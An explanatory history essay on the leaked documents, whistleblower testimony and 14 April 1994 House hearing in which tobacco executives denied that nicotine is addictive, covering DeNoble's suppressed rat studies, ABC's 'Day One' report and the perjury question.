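# Whistleblowers, leaked documents and the 1994 congressional tobacco hearings

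## Cigarette makers, nicotine and the law before 1994

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest US tobacco companies testified under oath to a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within a month outsiders had several thousand pages of leaked papers from one of those companies, Brown and Williamson. Over the next few years former company scientists told regulators and courts what they had seen at work. Employees of artificial intelligence companies have made disclosures since 2024, and the tobacco episode is a well-documented precedent for comparison. The tobacco disclosures did so much damage because of the position the companies had held in public and in court for the previous forty years.

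### The companies' position and the 1988 finding

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown and Williamson (the US arm of British-American Tobacco), Lorillard, American Tobacco and Liggett made nearly all the cigarettes Americans smoked. United States Tobacco, the seventh company at the hearing, sold snuff and chewing tobacco. The cigarette makers all maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer or heart disease, that nicotine was not addictive, and that anyone who smoked did so by choice. In 1954 they had published a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", promising to pay for independent research into smoking and health and to share the results. The body they founded to do this later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

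The denial of addiction contradicted the US government's official view. In 1988 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, sent Congress a report on nicotine with contributions from more than 50 scientists. Its main findings were that cigarettes and other forms of tobacco are addictive, that nicotine is the drug that causes the addiction, and that the processes involved are similar to those in addiction to heroin and cocaine (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, *Introduction, Overview, Summary, and Conclusions*, 1988).

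The scientists used explicit criteria for dependence, and three together were enough to establish it. First, the user takes the drug compulsively, driven by urges that can persist despite a wish to quit. Second, the drug reaches the brain and alters mood. Third, it acts as a reinforcer, meaning that taking it makes the user more likely to take it again. Tolerance, physical dependence, craving and relapse counted as supporting signs.

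Anyone who wanted to deny that tobacco was addictive could still cite the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, from 1964, which classed it as "habituating" and not "addicting". Experts at the time reserved "addicting" for drugs such as opiates and barbiturates, which produced clear physical dependence and, in their view, mainly harmed society and not just the user. But they also classed cocaine and amphetamines as "habituating", so the label did not mean a drug was harmless, and the World Health Organization dropped the distinction later the same year. The American Psychiatric Association listed tobacco dependence as a disorder in 1980. University College London judged that the 1988 report's main conclusions had stood up well to three decades of further research, according to DB Recovery Resources' *The 1988 US Surgeon General's report 'Nicotine Addiction'*.

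Outsiders could therefore learn that nicotine is addictive without an insider's help, but they could not see how much the companies knew about this, how early they knew it, or whether they designed cigarettes with it in mind.

### Forty years of lawsuits

Smokers had been trying to make the companies pay since 1954. The first plaintiff dropped the case after three months and filed it again, and the court dismissed it. By one count, smokers and their families brought 808 cases between 1954 and 1984, and none of them received any money. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, only 10 or 15 early cases ended in a verdict or ruling for the industry, and the plaintiffs gave up in most of the others. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* says these suits did not have a deep impact on tobacco control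 until about 30 years after the 1964 Surgeon General's report.

The early plaintiffs usually argued negligence or breach of an implied warranty. To show negligence, a lawyer had to prove that the maker knew enough about the danger to warn people or do more research, and no lawyer had evidence of that. Under the warranty theory, courts held manufacturers responsible only for risks they could foresee. From 1966, federal law required a health warning on every pack, so the companies could now tell a jury that the smoker had known the risk and accepted it, a defence called assumption of risk.

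The defence that smokers had accepted the risk worked very well in the second round of suits, which began in 1983, even though the companies denied that any risk had been proven. Jurors tended to blame the smoker. When a plaintiff's lawyer argued that an addicted person is not choosing freely, company lawyers pointed to the large number of Americans who had quit. They also searched the plaintiff's past for other risky or discreditable habits and told the jury about them.

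The companies also won by making lawsuits expensive to pursue. They refused to settle any case, took many depositions (sworn testimony outside the courtroom) and argued every motion they could. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer who defended R.J. Reynolds in the 1980s, told colleagues that they had not won by spending all of the company's money "but by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his".

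*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* best illustrates how hard it was for smokers to win damages from cigarette makers. Rose Cipollone, a dying smoker, sued in 1983. In 1988, four years after her death, a jury awarded $400,000. No other verdict came as close to ending the industry's record of never paying damages, but an appeals court overturned it. Her side spent about $3.5 million in expenses and lawyers' time, while *Time* magazine estimated the industry's spending at $75 million or more. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal labelling law barred claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers in their advertising and promotions after 1969, but it allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation and conspiracy to defraud. The family's lawyers saw little chance of proving that fraud had caused her illness, and they withdrew five months later.

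Legal scholars writing in 1993 mostly expected lawsuits to play a small part in tobacco policy. The Supreme Court's ruling turned out to matter more than the lost verdict, because the claims it still allowed depended on what the companies had known and said, and the evidence for that was in their own files.

### Two barriers around company research

The first barrier was attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client seeking legal advice out of evidence. It is meant to let people speak frankly to their lawyers, including about past wrongdoing. Under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege does not apply when the client wants advice in order to commit a crime or fraud. A related rule protects papers that lawyers prepare for litigation.

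The fight over tobacco research was largely about how much of the science the companies could bring under attorney-client privilege, which covers legal advice but does not obviously cover laboratory work. After the 1964 Surgeon General's report, the companies followed their lawyers' advice and began to fund "special projects" through the Council for Tobacco Research, separate from its ordinary grants, to develop evidence for lawsuits and congressional hearings. Susan Haines, who was suing over the death of a man who had smoked for 40 years, asked for the project papers. The companies handed over more than 2,000 documents and withheld about 1,500 as privileged.

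A court-appointed official who read the withheld papers considered nearly all of them ordinary preparation for litigation. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, disagreed in February 1992. Excerpts from his opinion, which PBS later published under the heading *Plaintiff v. Liggett Group*, include notes from a 1981 meeting of company lawyers. One lawyer recalled that if the Council's scientific director did not like a project, it became a lawyers' project. The same man said of another piece of research, "We did not want it out in the open." Sarokin concluded that the companies had used the privilege to hide damaging results, and that the exception applied.

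Sarokin's ruling lasted seven months before the appeals court threw it out, because he had relied on material from the Cipollone trial that the more junior judge whose decision he was reviewing had never seen. The appeals court also moved the case to a different judge, because Sarokin had opened his opinion by suggesting that the tobacco industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation", which was close to the question the jury would have to decide. By 1994, no court had made a final ruling that these papers were evidence of fraud, but Sarokin's opinion had already made extracts from five of them permanently public.

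The appeals court did approve his test for the exception. Aldisert (1992) wrote for the court in *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc* that the party seeking the documents must present evidence which, if believed, would support a finding that the exception's conditions are met. The company then has a right to answer. A weaker showing is enough for the judge to read the papers in private. Either way, a plaintiff needs some evidence of fraud from another source before seeing the documents most likely to prove it.

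Employees could have supplied the information, but confidentiality agreements were a second barrier. In these contracts, an employee promises not to reveal company information, often for years after leaving. If the employee talks, the company can sue for damages or ask a judge to order silence, which is a serious threat to a scientist with a mortgage even if the company might lose. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, whereas attorney-client privilege can keep the answer out of court altogether. A company scientist whose work had passed through the lawyers could face both barriers.

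### Why intent mattered

The power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, to regulate cigarettes depended on the word "intended" in the legal definition of a drug. Federal law counts anything sold to treat disease as a drug. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* also includes articles other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The definition of a medical device has a similar clause. Congress added this language in 1938 to cover products that acted on the body but had escaped the older law because their sellers made no medical claims.

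Although nicotine plainly acts on the body, the FDA had held for decades that it could not regulate cigarettes unless the seller made a health claim. The Federalist Society's *Tobacco-Free FDA* quotes a 1963 FDA enforcement guideline to that effect. The campaign group Action on Smoking and Health challenged this position in court and lost. In 1980 Judge Tamm, writing for a federal appeals court, deferred to the agency's reading of the statute. In effect, the FDA gave the companies the benefit of the doubt by assuming that they sold cigarettes for pleasure and that any effect of nicotine on the smoker's brain was incidental.

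Evidence from inside a company could remove doubt about whether it intended nicotine's effect on the body. If researchers had studied nicotine as a drug, and managers had then set its level to keep people smoking, the effect was hardly incidental. David Kessler, who ran the FDA at the time, later testified under oath that the agency had to establish both that nicotine affected the body and that the companies "intended" it to, "so we had to gather evidence regarding the question of intent" (Kessler 2004, *Written Direct Testimony*). Three weeks before the executives appeared before Congress, he had told a House subcommittee that manufacturers "may" be controlling nicotine levels in a way that created and sustained addiction, but he could not yet prove it (Kessler 1994, *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*).

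Proof of intent could also come from outside the companies. LSU's *Reading a case closely* sets out the three grounds on which the FDA found intent when it claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996. The effects of nicotine were so widely known that the makers could be presumed to intend them; consumers smoked mainly to get those effects; and the companies' own statements, research and actions showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. Only the third ground depended on company secrets, but it was also the hardest to explain away. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim, holding that Congress had never meant the agency to regulate tobacco.

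In a lawsuit, the same evidence could support a claim of fraud. If a smoker claims only that cigarettes are dangerous, the company can reply that the smoker knew. To prove fraud, the plaintiff must show that the company made a false statement about something important, knew it was false, and meant people to rely on it. An internal report on addiction and a public denial from the same date are together strong evidence that the company knew. They also weaken the assumption-of-risk defence, since it is hard to argue that a person accepted a risk the seller had misdescribed, and they can help to trigger the crime-fraud exception, which opens up more documents. The plaintiff still has to show that the deception caused the illness, which is where Cipollone's lawyers had stopped. Philip Morris recognised the danger from juries early. SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the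 Board* reproduces a talk to the company's directors on 30 March 1994 in which the speaker's "most serious concern" was that the bad publicity might change jurors' attitudes to its defence.

### Four ways out

A leak is the release of documents without the company's permission, usually to a reporter, a researcher or a politician. It can be fast, and it gives readers the company's own words. But the leaker chooses what to copy. The company can also claim that the papers are stolen or privileged and demand them back, and a judge may refuse to let a jury see them.

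Witnesses testify under oath at a hearing, at a trial or in a deposition. They can explain what a document meant and who read it, and they risk prosecution if they lie. The other side's lawyers will question their memory and point to any grudge they may hold.

A tip to a regulator may never become public. The insider tells an agency, often in confidence, where to look and what to ask for, and investigators then have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the informant. This suits people who fear exposure, but it works less well when the agency has no clear power to demand documents. The FDA had no clear power to demand them from cigarette makers in early 1994. A company could refuse even Congress when it requested documents rather than demanding them. Representative Henry Waxman wrote to Philip Morris in June 1994 asking for its papers on nicotine manipulation, and more than a year later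 he complained in the Congressional Record (1995) that the company had refused to provide them, with minor exceptions.

Courts can compel disclosure through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery can produce far more paper than any employee could carry out of a building, with much less argument about whether the documents are genuine. But it requires a plaintiff who can afford a long lawsuit. Haines's lawyers asked for the special-projects papers in July 1988 and waited two years for the companies' answer. In September 1992, eight years after the suit began, the appeals court sent the question of the papers back for a new judge to decide again.

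## Philip Morris's suppressed rat experiments and an informant at R.J. Reynolds

In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine's effects on rats at a Philip Morris laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company kept their most important results out of print for more than a decade, partly through a confidentiality agreement. Congress made the work public in the spring of 1994. A few weeks earlier, ABC had broadcast an interview with a disguised former R.J. Reynolds manager, who described how cigarette makers controlled nicotine.

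William Dunn of Philip Morris telephoned DeNoble, a young specialist in drug dependence at the University of Minnesota, in the winter of 1979, according to Salon's *Civil warrior* (2000). Dunn, who managed the company's psychology research, wanted help finding a substitute for nicotine. According to *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, prepared for the US government's later lawsuit against the industry, the new molecule had to keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without its harmful effect on the heart and blood vessels. DeNoble took the job because he thought he could make cigarettes safer. Company chemists sent him several hundred candidates, and one looked promising.

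The search for a nicotine substitute bears on intent, because a company that regarded nicotine's effect on the brain as incidental would have had no reason to insist that a replacement reproduce it. DeNoble had read the programme's reports back to about 1970 and could not recall one on nicotine that mentioned taste.

### The lever-pressing experiment

To judge the substitutes, the laboratory first needed a reliable way to measure how rewarding nicotine itself was. DeNoble's team used a method called self-administration, in which they connected a vein in each rat to a pump and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever delivered a dose of nicotine, and the other did nothing. If a rat presses the drug lever more and more often and keeps doing so, the drug is acting as a reinforcer.

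The second lever was a control. A drug that only made rats restless should increase pressing on both levers, but these rats favoured the one that delivered nicotine. They also pressed more for nicotine than for salt water. When the researchers gave the rats nicotine regardless of what they did, the rats took less of it themselves.

The team used 18 rats in 24-hour sessions, though not every rat went through every condition. DeNoble considered 18 a large number for this kind of study, in which researchers compare each rat with itself under different conditions. As the researchers cut the dose from 64 to 8 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, the rats at first took more doses, as if to make up the difference, and then fewer. When each dose required more presses, up to six, the rats worked harder and took about as many doses as before. Beyond six presses, they began to give up. DeNoble called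 nicotine a "weak reinforcer" because rats will work harder for cocaine or amphetamine.

Other scientists had already published at least three studies of rats giving themselves nicotine, but they had used food to encourage the animals, which made it hard to tell how much of the behavior was due to nicotine. DeNoble's team managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. They also gave the rats one of two blocking drugs. Mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, reduced the rats' intake, while hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, made no difference. The rats were therefore taking nicotine for its effects on the brain. Corrigall and Coen (1989), in *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule*, found the same pattern with both drugs at an independent laboratory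 in Toronto.

The rat experiments did not prove that people become addicted to cigarettes. DeNoble had written memos to his own managers explaining that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive, and he testified that the experiment was not designed to settle the question. Self-administration is one sign that people may abuse a drug, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a US government research agency, used the same basic procedure to test for that risk. But how hard a rat works for a drug only roughly indicates how addictive it is in people. Alcohol, like nicotine, is a weak reinforcer in rats, yet people can become addicted to it. Rats also cannot show a persistent urge to smoke despite wanting to quit, which the Surgeon General's scientists had looked for in people.

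The animals also received pure nicotine, whereas smokers inhale thousands of other chemicals with it. Rose (2006), in *Nicotine and nonnicotine factors in cigarette addiction*, notes that nicotine replacement has helped fewer smokers quit than doctors had hoped, perhaps because it leaves out other rewarding parts of smoking. DeNoble's laboratory had found a possible example in acetaldehyde, which is almost as abundant in cigarette smoke as nicotine. Rats pressed more for a mixture of the two than their responses to each chemical alone would predict. DeNoble testified that executives in New York then asked which ratio was the most reinforcing, and that his preliminary answer was about one to one. He did not know whether the company ever used this result in a cigarette.

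One result suited Philip Morris. When the researchers suddenly stopped giving rats nicotine after long exposure, the animals' behaviour did not change, which suggested they were not physically dependent on it. In a 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, his manager James Charles called this finding "most important for PM and the industry". DeNoble said this was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

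### Two withdrawals and a closed laboratory

Philip Morris kept the laboratory secret from the beginning. Staff brought the animals in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years DeNoble could not discuss the work with colleagues outside the project. In late 1982 he presented the work to executives in New York. By his account, the only question came from Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever".

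In January 1983 the company nevertheless allowed DeNoble to submit the self-administration study to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it for its September issue. Company lawyers arrived at the laboratory early that year and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents. Managers said the lawyers were there because the industry faced lawsuits. In July, Charles and the research director, Thomas Osdene, told DeNoble to withdraw the paper. He recalled hearing that the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine* reports that the journal's editor, Herbert Barry, later confirmed the forced withdrawal and called it highly unusual.

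Philip Morris's lawyers seem to have recognised the danger. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* quotes an undated draft in which Patrick Sirridge, one of the company's outside lawyers, said a study by DeNoble's team helped to "strengthen the adverse case of cigarette smoking as an addiction".

In November 1983 the company's president, Shep Pollack, watched the rats press for nicotine and asked whether this meant the drug was addicting. DeNoble testified that a company lawyer, Fred Newman, told him not to answer. Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same test. When DeNoble said yes, Newman replied, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!"

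On 5 April 1984 Charles told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble said he was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He could take a much lesser job, leave with a cash settlement, or stay on the payroll while he looked for work elsewhere. He chose the third option and soon found a job at a drug company.

The account of these conversations relies largely on the memory of a man who by then lectured on drug addiction for a living. Much of the rest is supported by documents, including the annual report of the rat results and the letters that Philip Morris sent him after he left.

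DeNoble's 1980 confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. The next year he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway and spoke at two scientific meetings. After the first talk, a company lawyer wrote to remind DeNoble of the agreement. After the second, the lawyer warned that any further breach "will result in action being taken". DeNoble phoned him and later described his own reaction to the call as "Fear, and lots of it." One paper had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the self-administration study a second time. The journal printed it in 2006.

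The effect on science is hard to judge. Jack Henningfield, a senior NIDA scientist, told reporters in 1994 that the first withdrawal had set the field back at least six years. But other laboratories had already reported that nicotine was a reinforcer, and the Surgeon General declared it addictive in 1988 without DeNoble's paper. The paper mattered more as evidence of what Philip Morris knew in 1983 and chose not to publish.

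### DeNoble and Mele before Congress

FDA investigators contacted DeNoble around February 1994, and he told them about the secrecy agreement. He met Waxman's staff in March and Kessler in early April. In the meantime, Kessler had told Waxman's subcommittee that the study existed, and Waxman released copies of it on 31 March.

Philip Morris denied suppressing the research and denied that the research had found nicotine addictive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994). It pointed to five publications that DeNoble had based on his nicotine work there, and said it had never sought an injunction against him. The company also said it knew of one occasion when he had skipped its review process, and that it had told him not to publish until he completed the review. That account may fit what happened in 1986, but it cannot explain what happened in 1983,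 when he had gone through the review and won approval. On addiction, the company was closer to the truth than some of the news coverage. Deseret News, for example, wrote that the researchers had reached the Surgeon General's conclusion five years early, a stronger claim than DeNoble ever made.

By the time DeNoble and Mele testified on 28 April, most of what the agreement protected was already public. Waxman had published the study, and the company's chief executive, William Campbell, had disputed its meaning under oath, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. The two scientists described the search for a nicotine substitute, the night-time deliveries of animals and the pressure to keep quiet after they left. They said company representatives had photographed one of them speaking at a conference.

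The Roanoke Times (1994) also quoted a 1980 memo in which Charles justified the nicotine programme as "a defensive response to the anti-smoking forces' criticisms of nicotine". Steve Parrish, a senior vice-president of Philip Morris USA, replied that industrial laboratories keep secrets for competitive reasons and that the company naturally wanted to understand its own products. He would not discuss the programme's goals until he had reviewed the documents. Competition could explain secrecy about a new molecule, but is a weaker explanation for withdrawing a paper on ordinary nicotine that the company had already cleared for publication.

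### "Day One" and the source called Deep Cough

ABC's news programme "Day One" broadcast the report on 28 February 1994. Clifford Douglas, an anti-tobacco lawyer, had suggested the story to the producer, Walt Bogdanich. It concerned reconstituted tobacco, a cheap filler made from stems, stalks and other parts of the plant. Soaking and pressing this material draws out the nicotine and flavour compounds, which manufacturers later apply to the finished sheet. *Up in Smoke* (Shepard, 1995) describes this as common knowledge in the industry but news to officials and consumers.

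The main inside source was a former R.J. Reynolds manager whose face and voice ABC disguised and whom journalists nicknamed "Deep Cough". The source said companies could control precisely how much nicotine they put back in, and that they did so "to keep the consumer happy". But Deep Cough also answered no when Bogdanich asked whether companies were boosting nicotine levels and whether they added nicotine to keep smokers addicted. ABC left those answers out. The full interview is good evidence that companies could set nicotine levels, but weak evidence of their motive.

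ABC also overstated its case. The correspondent, John Martin, asked an R.J. Reynolds scientist why the company was "artificially spiking" its cigarettes, which most people would take to mean adding nicotine. The programme showed lorries leaving a dock where suppliers mixed nicotine with alcohol, and it showed records of deliveries to Philip Morris in the 1980s. Tobacco companies used the mixture to apply flavourings, and they said it left only a tiny amount of nicotine on the tobacco.

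Philip Morris sued for libel in Richmond on 24 March. It asked for $5 billion in compensation and another $5 billion in punitive damages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Philip Morris files $10 billion libel suit* (1994). R.J. Reynolds filed its own suit the following February. Philip Morris also sought Bogdanich's and Martin's expense records to try to identify Deep Cough, as AJR, a journalism magazine, reported. Deep Cough had appeared on television in disguise, but the records could show where the reporters had traveled.

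To win, Philip Morris had to show that the report was false and that the journalists had doubted it or shown reckless disregard for the truth. ABC's outside lawyers reportedly put the network's chances of winning at 65 percent. But the unused answers would have looked bad in court, and the jury would have come from tobacco country. One supplier had also told ABC that he made nicotine extracts for tobacco companies, then denied in his deposition that he had ever sold any to an American company.

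### What ABC took back

ABC settled in August 1995 and reportedly paid $15 million towards the companies' legal fees. Bogdanich and Martin refused to sign the apology. Philip Morris reprinted it in about 700 full-page advertisements under the words "Apology accepted". Frontline's *apology accepted* reproduces the text.

ABC withdrew its claim that Philip Morris adds significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources. It also said it did not dispute the company's statements that it adds no measurable nicotine from outside sources and that its finished cigarettes contain less nicotine than natural tobacco.

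The network did not withdraw what it described as the main subject of its reports, the charge that companies use the reconstitution process to control nicotine levels and keep people smoking. Philip Morris "categorically" denied the charge. Its point about natural tobacco did not answer the charge, because a company can lower the nicotine in a cigarette and still choose how much to leave.

Three weeks before the apology, Waxman had put new evidence on this question into the Congressional Record. Philip Morris scientists had written in May 1974 that they were "systematically manipulating tar and nicotine parameters of cigarettes" to find the ratio smokers would like best. The passage shows that the company deliberately studied nicotine levels, though it does not by itself show that the company used the results in the cigarettes it sold.

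A trial might have settled the matter, because ABC had obtained thousands of pages of Philip Morris's internal documents through discovery. After the settlement, a Virginia judge ordered the sealed papers to be returned to the company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABC-Philip Morris Libel Suit Still Smolders*. Other broadcasters could see how expensive a tobacco story might be, and within months CBS, fearing a lawsuit, held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown and Williamson executive.

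## The hearing of 14 April 1994

On 14 April 1994 the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, chaired by the California Democrat Henry Waxman, questioned the heads of seven tobacco companies, who had never before testified to Congress together. The session lasted more than six hours, according to the Roanoke Times' *Cigarettes* (1994). The executives' denial that nicotine was addictive became the hearing's best-known moment and led to a criminal investigation that lasted until 1999.

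### Why the executives came

The hearing continued an inquiry that the subcommittee had opened on 25 March, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Regulation of tobacco products* (1995) includes both days. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that on the first day Kessler, whose agency was considering whether to regulate cigarettes, said some of them might qualify as "high-technology nicotine delivery systems". On 31 March Waxman wrote to Lorillard to announce a second hearing and to ask, among other things, what research the company had done on nicotine's effects. The subcommittee was also about to consider a bill to restrict smoking in public places.

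The executives appear to have come by invitation, although the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Testimony* states that they "were subpoenaed". In Frontline's transcript, Andrew Tisch of Lorillard refers to Waxman's "invitational letter", and Donald Johnston of American Tobacco mentions "your letter inviting us to this hearing". In the official record, which Jeffrey Wigand's website reprints in part as *Testimony of the 7 CEOs of Big Tobacco*, the subcommittee met "pursuant to notice". The only subpoena threat that reporters described came during the hearing and concerned documents. Refusing the invitation would have looked bad, and the executives also wanted to answer Kessler. William Campbell of Philip Morris thanked Waxman for giving him a forum.

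The other four were James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, Edward Horrigan of Liggett, Thomas Sandefur of Brown and Williamson and Joseph Taddeo of United States Tobacco. All seven took the oath, along with the scientists, manufacturing chiefs and lawyer who came with them. Sandefur chose not to read his opening statement aloud.

### One question and seven answers

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told the executives that he would go down the row and wanted only a yes or no. "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" he asked. Campbell replied, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." James Johnston instead said that cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction" because there was no intoxication. Wyden counted that as a no and said he just wanted their belief on the record. The remaining five then gave nearly identical answers, according to Frontline's transcript.

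Wyden supplied the verb in "I believe", so it need not have been a lawyer's precaution. He had used it three times before Taddeo, the third to answer, spoke. If he had asked whether nicotine was addictive, each man would have had to give an answer as fact or visibly avoid doing so. Campbell had already given one in his opening remarks, when he said flatly that "cigarette smoking is not addictive". Horrigan was more careful and said that Liggett did not believe there was any such thing as an addicting level of nicotine.

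### Coffee, quitters and intoxication

Campbell pointed out that coffee contains caffeine and that few people seem to enjoy coffee without it, and asked whether that made coffee drinkers drug addicts. James Johnston said that Kessler's definition of addiction would cover most people who drink coffee, tea or cola, since many of them feel a strong urge for a cup each morning and have withdrawal symptoms if they stop. Waxman replied that Twinkies, another product Johnston had compared with cigarettes, "don't kill a single American a year". That was a fair answer to anyone who thought cigarettes harmless, but it did not address the argument about addiction, because a drug can be addictive without killing people.

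The Surgeon General's 1988 criteria are a better answer to Johnston's comparison with caffeine, because they count withdrawal, which he emphasised, as only a supporting sign of addiction. If caffeine also met the main criteria, that would be a reason to call it addictive too. Johnston also compared cigarette makers with brewers and winemakers, who carefully control the alcohol in their drinks. This was an odd comparison, since many people are addicted to alcohol.

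The executives relied most on the number of people who had quit. Campbell said there were more than 40 million former smokers in the United States and that 90 percent of them had stopped without outside help. He took these figures from the 1988 report, which nevertheless concluded that nicotine was addictive. The two findings were consistent, because addiction as the report defined it makes stopping difficult but not impossible. A count of former smokers also does not show how often they had failed before, or how many of the 50 million Americans who still smoked had tried to stop. Waxman, a former smoker, said he had needed several attempts, and James Johnston accepted that some smokers found it hard. Horrigan remarked that most quitters had managed without the Betty Ford Clinic, but some people also give up heroin and alcohol without a clinic. The figures did support the narrower claim that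 smokers could choose to quit, which company lawyers needed juries to believe.

On intoxication, Campbell said nobody was likely to be arrested for driving under the influence of cigarettes. James Johnston asked whether people would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked or with one who had just drunk a couple of beers or snorted cocaine. Both men were right that smoking does not intoxicate people in this way. Johnston was also right about the "classic" definition, if he meant the World Health Organization's from the 1950s, which described addiction as a state of intoxication. But the organisation had abandoned that approach in 1964. The 1988 criteria require a drug to alter mood, which it can do without intoxicating anyone. The FDA had told the subcommittee that inhaled nicotine reaches the brain in seven to nine seconds, setting off reactions that reinforce the addiction.

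Campbell also disputed the importance of the suppressed rat study. Jack Henningfield, the government scientist, had told the subcommittee in March that he could not cite the study in his reviews because it was unpublished. Campbell said Henningfield had cited it in a 1984 review.

### Disease, nicotine levels and research

James Johnston said that smoking "may" cause lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, but that he did not know whether it did. He rejected the Surgeon General's estimate of more than 400,000 deaths a year as the product of a computer model, which he said allowed the same person to die up to four times. He complained that the evidence on cancer was "epidemiological as opposed to empirical", meaning that it came from statistics on groups of people and that no laboratory study had confirmed it. The contrast makes little sense, because epidemiologists observe real smokers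 and real deaths, and an experiment that made people smoke for 30 years would be unethical.

Tisch had testified in a deposition a year earlier that he did not believe smoking caused cancer, and he stood by that. Waxman asked whether he understood how isolated this left him from the scientific community. "I do, sir," Tisch said. Campbell said nobody had proved a link, though he might one day be convinced.

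The executives had a stronger case when they denied "spiking" cigarettes with nicotine. American Tobacco applied flavourings with alcohol that federal rules required to be made undrinkable, which the supplier did by adding nicotine. Donald Johnston said this contributed three to five parts of nicotine per million, while the tobacco itself was 2 to 2.5 percent nicotine, several thousand times as much. Campbell said that Philip Morris's manufacturing methods lowered nicotine. Filters cut the amount a smoker received by 35 to 45 percent, and air holes cut it further. Compared with plain tobacco rolled in paper, a Marlboro delivered half as much nicotine and a Merit Ultima a tenth.

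The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* reported that all the executives accepted they could adjust nicotine by blending different tobaccos. They said they blended to suit different tastes and denied doing it to keep people addicted, so the disagreement was largely about the purpose of blending. Waxman returned to it in the Congressional Record in July 1995, when he compared Campbell's testimony with a 1979 Philip Morris plan. The plan justified the company's behavioural research programme, which DeNoble joined, as a way to help develop "new and improved smoking products". Philip Morris maintained that it had never commercialised the research.

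Campbell's best evidence against a plot to addict smokers was Next, a cigarette with almost no nicotine. Philip Morris had spent more than $300 million on the process for removing nicotine and on the launch, and the product failed. A company interested only in keeping people addicted would have had little reason to make it. But its failure suggested that nicotine was a large part of what smokers were paying for.

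James Johnston thought the real issue was whether to outlaw cigarettes. He accused health campaigners of seeking "back-door prohibition" and complained that they attacked even the companies' attempts to address their concerns. The campaigners had petitioned the FDA to ban both Philip Morris's nearly nicotine-free cigarette and a Reynolds product with almost no tar. If the FDA regulated cigarettes as a drug, he said, it would in effect ban them. The objection was serious because companies may not sell a drug unless the FDA finds it safe, and the Supreme Court relied partly on that difficulty when it ruled against the agency in 2000.

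Waxman and Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat, demanded all the companies' studies, notes and memos on nicotine. Campbell answered that Philip Morris had the right not to publish the 1983 rat study. Tisch said that Lorillard had never studied nicotine's effects on the body or mind. Under pressure, the executives agreed to hand over their animal research and related papers, though Philip Morris did little to keep that promise. When James Johnston refused to release trade secrets, Waxman threatened him with a subpoena.

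The executives thought the hearing was unfair. Tisch objected that Waxman had questioned the integrity of Alexander Spears, Lorillard's vice-chairman, at a press conference the day before, and that Waxman's staff had then refused Spears a separate slot to respond. Horrigan was "appalled", and Campbell called the session "theater bordering on circus". They had some grounds for complaint. Waxman cut off James Johnston when he tried to explain his objection to the death estimate, and Wyden did the same on addiction. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Thomas Bliley, who represented a tobacco-growing district in Virginia, defended the executives. Most cigarette companies' shares rose after the hearing, and Philip Morris gained $2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conclusive Evidence That Tobacco Causes Revenue*.

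### Why nobody faced a perjury charge

Perjury is a deliberate lie under oath about something that matters to the proceeding. The federal statute, which Meehan (1994) quoted to the Attorney General in *Meehan Memo*, applies to a witness who wilfully states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". The penalty was up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $2,000, or both.

An executive who said "I believe" could still have broken this law, because claiming to hold a belief he did not hold is a lie. But such a lie is very hard to prove. If an executive testifies that his factory never added nicotine, prosecutors can look for invoices and for evidence that he saw them. If he testifies that he believes nicotine is not addictive, they have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not believe it. The scientific consensus is not enough, because people sincerely believe things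 that scientists reject. An old company memo calling nicotine addictive is not enough either, unless prosecutors can show that he read it and agreed with it. They would need evidence of his own views, such as testimony from a colleague who had heard him say the opposite. Wigand later made an accusation of this sort against Sandefur, his former boss.

The meaning of "addictive" was another obstacle to a perjury charge. "I have a common-sense definition of addiction," Campbell told the subcommittee. "I'm a smoker and I'm not a drug addict." He may well have meant it. The Supreme Court had held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it is misleading, and that the questioner has to press for a clear one. James Johnston's remark about "classic definitions" was arguably true, and Wyden had moved on without pressing him for a clearer answer.

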